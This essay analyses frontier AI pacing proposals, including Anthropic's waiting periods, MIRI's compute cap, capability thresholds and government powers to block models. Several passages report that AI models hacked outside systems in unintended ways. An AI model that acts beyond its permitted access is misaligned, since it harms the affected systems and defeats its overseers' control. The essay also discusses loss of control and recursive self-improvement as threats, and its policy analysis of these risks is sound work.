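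Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law would prevent such agreements. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified. Anthropic has arranged embedded evaluators on its own, but the steps that limit speed depend on others. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination before any serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks that starting at home may be better in practice, which is closer to Amodei's order.

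Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Unlike Amodei, he concludes that the companies should not police themselves and that Amodei should not set the pace, because he thinks a handful of unconstrained companies racing for customers and investors is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Amodei partly answers this in his plan by asking governments to make the other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment, and in November he went further and outlined a law. Until Congress passes one, though, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait and which of its models count, and Karpf objects to this arrangement.

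### The speed limit

The law Amodei outlined on November 30 would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Its principles on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators mostly concern what companies must examine and show to others, although the testing principle would let testers block a model. The other two, the speed limit and the pacing principle, are about speed.

The speed limit starts from the observation that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities (Amodei, quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). At one end, AI companies have for years used models to filter data and make chips run more efficiently. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involved or able to follow. Amodei calls this extreme "full RSI", thinks AI may be capable of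 it in the near future, and says it would be dangerous for any company to do it. The law therefore needs to draw a line somewhere between the two ends.

He proposes a waiting period. When a developer finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable until the period ended. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially, so that people had time to study the new model before it influenced the next one. The rule would not cap the compute in a training run or forbid the developer to start one, and older models could still help with research. Parekh believes that no other head of a frontier lab had proposed such a limit.

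Anthropic adopted a wait for itself that is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei recommends for the law. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. Amodei described this as an experiment and a "first small step". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to the pressure on AI labs to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before, and Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the wait to cost much.

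Amodei answers that the company may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. Häggström adds that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks this refusal is morally wrong, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He supports what participants in a current debate call SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness".

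A wait is also harder to check than a halt. An evaluator can confirm that a company has stopped training by looking at its computing clusters. During a wait, the clusters keep running and staff may use the new model for safety work, so an evaluator has to know what each task is for. Some tasks serve both safety and the development of the next model. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful to the engineers building its successor.

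### How much time would the waits add?

Häggström supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI from taking control. He calls this optimistic, since the real number may be much smaller. If all research stopped during each wait, Anthropic's 14 days would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. The same calculation for the proposed law gives 6 × 60 = 360 days and 6 × 90 = 540 days.

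Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Over six generations, Anthropic's own wait would add less than a quarter of a year, a 60-day wait would add five days less than a year, and a 90-day wait would add about a year and a half. Adding two full years would require a wait of about 122 days, which Amodei's proposal would let the agency set.

These totals are the most that the waits could add, because people and older models would continue the research in the meantime. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the work done during a wait of *W* days would have taken *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the wait delays the developer by *W* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. For example, if the new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is half the length of each wait.

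| Wait after each model | Added over six generations if research stops | Added if the new model would double research speed | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 84 days | 42 days | 26 |
| 60 days (proposed law) | 360 days | 180 days | 6 |
| 90 days (proposed law) | 540 days | 270 days | 4 |

Six 14-day waits would add about eight days in all if each model were only 10% better at research than the one before, and about 76 days if each were ten times better. A waiting period delays a developer little while AI progress is gradual and more as progress speeds up, which fits Amodei's aim of preventing a runaway.

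The last column of the table shows the same effect in another way. If every generation needs help from the one before, a wait limits how many generations can follow each other in a year. A developer that now takes three months per generation would take at most 15% longer with a 14-day wait. If AI automated enough of the work that a generation took a week, the same wait would triple the time. Anthropic's rule would still allow up to 26 generations a year, a pace that few people worried about losing control of AI would consider slow.

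A wait would not always slow progress. If a developer needs two weeks to test and secure a new model before letting engineers use it for research, a 14-day wait over the same period adds no delay, and a longer one adds only the extra days. The next training run may also be held up by something else, such as a lack of chips or data, in which case the new model's help would not have brought it forward. Developers could also work on two generations at once, so that a model's wait falls while its successor is already in training. The proposed law applies the wait to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid it by improving its models in many small steps, none of them significant, unless the agency measured the total gain.

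### The pacing principle and the delayed training run

The pacing principle is stricter on paper than a waiting period. As Parekh summarizes it, the law would set capability thresholds and block the training or deployment of models that lack matching gains in safety and security. A waiting period ends on a known date whatever anyone has learned in the meantime, but under the pacing principle, a company whose safety work stalled could not train its next model until that work caught up, however long that took. The principle could therefore halt individual companies while their better-prepared rivals continued. How much it would restrict depends on where the law set the thresholds and who judged whether the safety gains were enough.

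Anthropic itself postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is at least three times as long as the 14-day wait, and it is easier to check because one only has to establish whether the run has begun.

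According to Parekh, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. For a company in a race, moving staff may be the hardest of these steps to fake, because it takes scarce people away from the work that wins customers. But Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a promise.

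The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to better safety practices, and that it draws competitors into both races. He considers this a bad bargain because even the best of these practices are "woefully inadequate". He also doubts that Anthropic needs to be in front, since Amodei concedes that a company can influence others from second place. Amodei replies that his strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The six-week delay gives this reply some support, but Anthropic is still racing if it slows down only as far as its lead allows.

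Häggström argues for stopping by comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver knows the edge is close but not where it is. He wrote that Amodei's September plan was like slowing from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour when the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. The comparison is fair if the fog never lifts, because a slower car still goes over the edge, only later. Amodei is betting that alignment research will make the dangers easier to see, and that slowing down will give him time to spot them. Pessimists and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how fast researchers can learn to see danger in advance, and a few weeks of delay reveals little about that.

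### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Altman and Hassabis both agreed with the September plan within hours, according to Parekh. OpenAI had already suspended part of its training for two weeks in the summer. Amodei also credits OpenAI with a new capability metric based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The metric doesn't slow development itself, but any rule that depends on how capable a model is needs one like it.

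In late September Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and that on September 29 it launched a new personal assistant and other products meant to make AI more independent. The same day The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Delaying the share sale may spare Altman some pressure from shareholders, but it does not limit what OpenAI trains.

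Google DeepMind has voiced support, but Hassabis's endorsement neither committed the company to a wait nor postponed a model. Staff there signed the employees' statement, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed that accord on September 29 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls that monitor capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems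 they uncover. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a response to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

None of these controls limits speed. A company could satisfy them all while training as fast as its chips allow, as long as it fixed the problems its auditors found. Amodei counts the accord as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. The accord creates no legal duty, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves, twelve days after Karpf had asked whether they should be allowed to. Amodei told reporters that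 it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

### Is any delay dangerous?

Some people in government and industry think even pacing goes too far. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology. Parekh reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented from the September plan. Huang has long disagreed with Amodei about China and open-source AI.

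Amodei's September essay contains the best argument that delay would lead to deaths. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If the waits in the proposed law postponed such cures by 540 days, many people would die in the interval. The speed limit would avoid part of this harm because it would restrict only the use of a new model to build better models. Scientists could use the same model to study diseases from the first day, unless its developer or another rule held it back. Stronger models would still be delayed. Amodei accepts that delay because he fears that a serious loss of control would be worse, and he expects progress to "still seem fast".

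China is the harder problem for the plan. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Waits of 60 to 90 days that took full effect over six generations would add 360 to 540 days, so a law that bound only American companies could use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Mowshowitz reports Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei asks Congress for three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, alongside tighter export controls. Anthropic's 14-day wait does not need these measures, since it would add only 84 days over six generations, which fits within even a six-month lead. But a wait long enough to add the year Amodei wants would depend on the chip controls working.

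## Would they accept a hard limit on computing power?

The chip controls in Amodei's plan would limit how much computing power China can buy, but not how much Anthropic can use. People debating compute limits often confuse export controls like these with compute caps, which forbid training runs above a set size, and compute thresholds, which only place extra requirements on large runs. Anthropic and OpenAI both want export controls and accept extra requirements for the most capable models, but neither appears to have endorsed a cap on its own training.

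A law can combine a cap with a lower threshold. Aguirre, for example, would apply safety standards to runs between the two.

### How do people measure training compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. An inspector who knows the hardware can estimate this by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on low-precision numbers, and Scher and colleagues assume it reaches half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years.

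Someone who knows the model but not the hardware can estimate training compute from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from. For each token (piece of text), training takes roughly six operations per parameter (adjustable number): two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues give. The leading American developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can only make rough guesses about their models.

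### What would a real cap forbid?

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training covers the later stages of training and any further training of a model that predates the treaty. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody could recall the released models, so the treaty would let people keep using them but not improve them much.

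A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code, its training data and an estimate of the compute. On-site inspectors for both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities. It could also let some projects, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, exceed the cap under supervision.

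The table shows how long different clusters of H100s would take to reach each limit, on the assumptions above.

| Cluster | 10²² FLOP (MIRI's monitoring starts) | 10²³ FLOP (MIRI's post-training cap) | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's training cap) | 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre's cap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 chips | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
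| 100,000 chips | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

When MIRI published its draft treaty, the largest data centers had the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. A 90-day frontier training run on 100,000 of them would use about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 770 times MIRI's cap, and would break the treaty within three hours. The treaty would also prohibit much smaller runs, such as the one for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable model, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Aguirre's cap would allow the 90-day run, but a developer with 300,000 H100s would reach it in 39 days.

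Under MIRI's treaty, a developer could keep selling access to its existing models, so the cap would end the race for better models without shutting the companies down. Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of warships.

### How well does compute track danger?

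Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training.

As algorithms improve, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, 15 months after the draft, a training run at MIRI's cap would produce a model as capable as one trained with four times as much compute in 2025, the amount used for DeepSeek-R1. After five years, it would match one trained with 243 times as much. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

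As algorithms improve, a government would have to keep lowering its cap and inspect ever smaller clusters. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have to fall below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would also restrict research into better algorithms.

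A training cap also would not limit the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models give better answers when they can use more of it. Mowshowitz's *AI #172* quotes a recommendation from Noam Brown, who helped build OpenAI's first reasoning models, that companies' safety policies account for this when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Run-time compute also speeds up research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day, and that AI agents did 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

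There is still good reason to think compute matters. METR has found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, as has compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives better algorithms, and derive that the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute. If they are right, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of task length. But their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI without extra chips, and this is one of the outcomes pessimists most want a cap to prevent.

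Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do much of the work of building AI, governments would have to control how developers run models as well as how they train them. Amodei believes recursive self-improvement has begun. If he is right, MIRI's training cap may already be inadequate by its designers' own reasoning, unless the restrictions on research also work.

### What limits on themselves have developers proposed?

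OpenAI came closest to proposing a cap two months after the pause letter. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever suggested that developers might agree, with the backing of a new organization, to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". Alternatively, major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join.

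OpenAI gave no rate for the growth limit and no unit for measuring capability. A growth limit is looser than a cap because the permitted level rises every year. OpenAI mentioned compute only in a separate proposal for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Projects above the threshold would face inspections, audits and possibly limits on release, but not an automatic ban.

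In November 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, the quantity behind OpenAI's perplexity metric. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a developer could stay under a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

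Parekh reports that Altman and Brockman published an essay on November 30 calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards proved effective. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September. But they proposed no role for government and no enforcement, so the limits would bind only companies that chose to accept them.

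Anthropic came closest to accepting a hard limit in September, when Amodei suggested two ways to control the pace of frontier AI development, according to Parekh. The government could limit the compute that developers spend on capabilities research, or it could use the capability thresholds that later became his pacing principle. By November he preferred the thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows developers down.

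Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe in detail how a limit on research compute might work. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the model and the data, and publish how much compute went to capabilities research. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. They argue that basic logs would be unreliable if a company were determined to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. A limit on the share also loosens as a company's total compute grows. After 3.3-fold growth, a company could use as much compute for capabilities research at 20% as it once did at 66%.

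Google DeepMind and Safe Superintelligence have said much less about compute. Hassabis's July framework relies on testing. Sutskever put his name to the 2023 growth limit, but as a founder of OpenAI, a year before he started Safe Superintelligence. Neither company appears to have backed a cap, though an endorsement could exist in a little-noticed interview or government submission. The lack of an endorsement is more telling for Anthropic and OpenAI, because both published detailed policy proposals in 2026.

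### Which rules on compute do they support?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for models above a compute threshold. He also wants export controls tightened because, he wrote, they played a major part in America's AI lead. In August he told Fortune (2026) that many of the rules Anthropic has favored exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets.

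OpenAI prefers to base developers' duties on what their models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" regulation of the handful of labs at the frontier. Lehane also wrote that developers should meet certain safety bars even if that means slowing down. OpenAI has, however, supported a law with a compute threshold, California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

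OpenAI wants America's total supply of compute to grow. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for stronger export controls and more investment in chips, energy and infrastructure to protect the country's compute advantage, and calls leadership in compute "a frontier safety strategy". It also argues that democratic governments, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. A legislature could then choose a cap, but OpenAI does not recommend one.

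Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing on November 2, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The largest training run that MIRI would allow needs only about $500,000 worth of chips running for two years.

These commitments do not prove that Anthropic would fight a cap, because the same chips can run existing models for customers, which MIRI would allow. But Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, and it might struggle to attract customers if it could not train better models. Parekh points out that a cap on compute would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not. A developer that owes $895 billion therefore has a commercial reason to prefer thresholds.

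### Are their objections to a cap sound?

Amodei objects that limits on compute do not reward safety. That is true of a fixed cap, but the objection is weaker against a cap that rises when developers reach agreed safety milestones, which is roughly how Pachocki would have labs treat limits on loss. Capability thresholds also carry a risk that a cap avoids, because developers find out what a model can do only by training it, and by then someone could steal it or it could misbehave inside the company. Amodei would also let the government block training runs, but officials would have to judge the danger of a model that did not yet exist.

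OpenAI presumably prefers capability-based rules because compute is a weak measure. Amodei accepts compute as a trigger for testing, so he can hardly object that it is too crude for any legal use. But he can reasonably object that mistakes do more harm under a cap. A testing threshold that catches a harmless model makes its developer pay for some unnecessary tests, whereas a cap stops anyone from using the model. This is a good argument for a high cap or exemptions, but it has less force for people who think a single undetected dangerous model could kill everyone.

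The OpenAI founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then. A cap strict enough to prevent superintelligence would face the same problem. But inspecting large data centers requires much less surveillance than watching everyone. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, though they expect the search to become difficult below 100. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says the industry's dependence on a very specific supply chain for compute is a significant source of leverage. The founders' argument is stronger against a cap meant to last for decades, because better algorithms would keep reducing the size of the clusters that inspectors had to find. MIRI would respond by interviewing researchers and restricting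 what they may study, which is much closer to the surveillance regime the founders described.

Developers also fear losing ground to China. This objection is sound insofar as a cap on American companies alone would shrink the lead that export controls are meant to protect. But the case for export controls assumes that less compute means weaker AI. Amodei writes in his June essay that over a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, which link computing power to capability. Anyone who uses this link to justify export controls cannot also claim that a cap at home would have no effect. A cap that China shared would avoid the problem, and Anthropic's June statement on a verified joint pause suggests the company might consider one. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have named an amount of compute it would accept even on those terms.

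Hassabis objects to a long moratorium because chips would keep improving until it ended, and the same objection applies to a fixed cap. Raising the cap as chips improve would stop the gap between permitted and possible training runs from widening, but it would also let training grow every year.

Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. A cap near Aguirre's level would do this, since only the developers with the largest clusters would reach it.

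Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try to slow AI soon and warns that policymakers will adopt a flawed mechanism unless someone develops a better one first. A compute cap is an obvious candidate because a legislature can write it as a single number. Amodei acknowledged in June that governments may need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes. He did not say whether those measures would include a cap, although inspectors control nuclear material largely by tracking its quantity.

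## Should a government be able to block a new model?

In June 2026 Amodei still thought airplanes were the better comparison, and he used it to argue that the government should be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. OpenAI and Google published plans for frontier models the same month. All three call for outside scrutiny but would give officials very different powers.

The mildest rule is disclosure, which requires developers to publish their safety plans and test results. Mandatory evaluation adds a test by someone outside the company, and some proposals also let the tester recommend changes. The developer still decides whether to release the model unless officials can block a release or recall a model already in use. Licensing is stricter still, because it forbids release without official approval, and its strictest form requires approval before training.

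Officials can refuse a model under either a power to block or a duty to get approval, but the two rules lead to different outcomes when the evidence is unclear. Suppose officials could block a model only by showing at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, while an approval rule made the developer show that the chance was below 0.1%. If the tests could show neither, the developer could release the model under the first rule but not under the second. The outcomes also differ when the agency is overworked, because models it hasn't reviewed can be released under the first rule but must wait under the second. Pessimists expect tests of the most capable models to be inconclusive, so they care a great deal about which outcome is the default.

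### Anthropic's aviation regulator

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked lawmakers to require disclosure. Amodei explains in his June essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He now wanted Congress to set up a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which frontier models would go through technical testing and the government could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

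Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a legislative proposal that accompanied the essay, sets out the details. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak speed for standard 16-bit training would pass the compute threshold in about 56 hours, so the revenue and spending thresholds would be the main way smaller companies are exempted.

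Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish the results when they released a notably more capable model, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. Starting six months after the law passed, they would also have to regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish its own review.

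A government agency would check this material for required documents the developer did not publish, an evaluator that was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, an evaluator that had too little time or access, and a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. If it found any of these faults, the agency could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the fault, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

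Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power, and leaves Congress to choose among them. The agency might have to sue instead of acting on its own, except for temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. It might have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. Another option would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. If the government's scientists thought a model was unsafe but the developer and its evaluator both judged it safe, the agency could act only by finding fault with the evaluator, which could leave it unable to block a model when blocking is most needed. Anthropic admits that companies might shop for lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

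The FAA is stricter than Anthropic's framework. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, and the manufacturer needs the FAA's permission even to fly a prototype. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. The evaluator would review the latest risk report, and since these could come six months apart, a model might be on sale for months before a review covered it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as an agency that could block releases from the start. That description fits his essay better than it fits the framework, in which Anthropic says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

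The framework gives the agency no power over training. It covers internal use mainly through the risk reports, which must include any substantially riskier model that the developer runs only inside the company. It is unclear whether the agency could stop such use. The agency's remedies apply to "deployment". Anthropic uses that word elsewhere in the document for both internal use and public release, but does not say that a ban would cover both.

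In November, Amodei made clear that he thinks the government should be able to block a new model. His testing principle, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), would let it block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk. Government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing, which would make it harder for a developer to choose a friendly evaluator. Developers would also have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally.

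Amodei made this proposal less than six months after the one in June, and it is much stronger. The government could block a model, but developers could still start training without waiting for permission. The proposal is also much less detailed. Anthropic's framework defines the faults that would justify a ban, whereas the passage Stanton quotes calls for a "well-defined administrative process" without describing one or specifying how large a risk would be unacceptable.

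### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form an agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. A license for an "effort" could cover training as well as release, so this was the strictest position that any of the three companies' leaders had taken before Congress. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him at a May 2025 hearing how a heavy system of prior government approval would affect America's chances in the AI race, Altman said it would be "disastrous".

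OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, falls between these two statements. OpenAI wants Congress to give permanent legal authority and more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI. Once CAISI has enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend changes. OpenAI writes that CAISI's role should be "not to approve or block deployments".

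The developer would then decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. OpenAI relies on publicity and customers to discourage a reckless release. It also wants federal agencies to stop using unevaluated frontier systems, so a developer that avoided testing would lose government business. A developer that took the test and ignored the results would keep that business, because the ban as OpenAI words it covers only unevaluated systems.

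The blueprint also gives CAISI a deadline for finishing evaluations. If the agency missed it, for lack of staff, hardware or any other reason, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects developers from a slow bureaucracy, but it also means that developers would benefit if the agency were underfunded. The blueprint partly guards against this by postponing the duty until CAISI can carry it out, although nobody knows how long that would take.

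Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the plan reasonable. He saw testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, as the way to keep evaluation from turning into licensing. Zvi Mowshowitz also praised the plan in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, but asked what would happen if a test came back "flashing red". He expects that national security officials would step in whether or not a law allowed it, and that the labs would cooperate. If he is right, the government would have a veto under OpenAI's plan too, but there would be no rules for using it.

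OpenAI rejects a government veto, but its proposal does cover internal use. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically assess developers above certain capability thresholds. They would examine security, the internal use of highly capable models, and progress toward recursive self-improvement, which OpenAI calls potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. The assessors would report to CAISI but would have no power to block anything.

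The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The same is true of Anthropic's framework, in which Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

Altman published another proposal in the Financial Times that summer. Axios describes it as a US-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Members would use access to frontier models and markets to make others comply. This goes further than the blueprint, because a company that needed a certificate to reach customers would be close to needing approval. But it depends on an organization that no government has agreed to create.

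### Google and its chief AI scientist

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a private regulator, funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency. The proposal is based partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. At first, each developer would follow its own published safety framework, and an auditor would check its compliance once a year. Before releasing a substantially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the regulator that it had followed its framework and done suitable tests.

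An attestation is a promise, so the regulator would have nothing to approve. The audit reports would stay confidential, whereas the evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would publish their reviews. A company could also respond to the findings before the auditor finished writing them up. Google says developers might later have to submit models to substantive audits, once the regulator has adopted tested standards.

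Hassabis went further a few weeks later, in the essay proposing a body that might one day coordinate a slowdown. Under his proposal, developers would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing method had proved reliable, frontier models would be "required to pass it to be deployed in the US market". The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass.

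If a model must pass tests before release, it needs approval before release. The later stage of Hassabis's plan is therefore stricter about releases than Anthropic's June framework, although press coverage presented Amodei as wanting the tougher regulator. But Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the testing had proved reliable, and his essay is personal, while Google published the paper with the weaker terms under its own name. The table compares the proposals.

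| Proposal | Before or after a release | Internal use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | License needed above a capability level | License could cover it | License could cover it |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Mandatory test, recommendations only | Periodic outside assessment | No power to stop it |
| Google, June 2026 | Developer attests; audits each year | No specific rule | No specific rule |
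| Anthropic, June 2026 | Power to block or restrict after a fault | Risk reports; power to block unclear | No power to stop it |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Voluntary review, later a required pass | No specific rule | Possible coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Power to block | Power to block | Power to block |

According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require outside verification of the most powerful models. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This resembles the version of Anthropic's June plan in which the agency has to sue.

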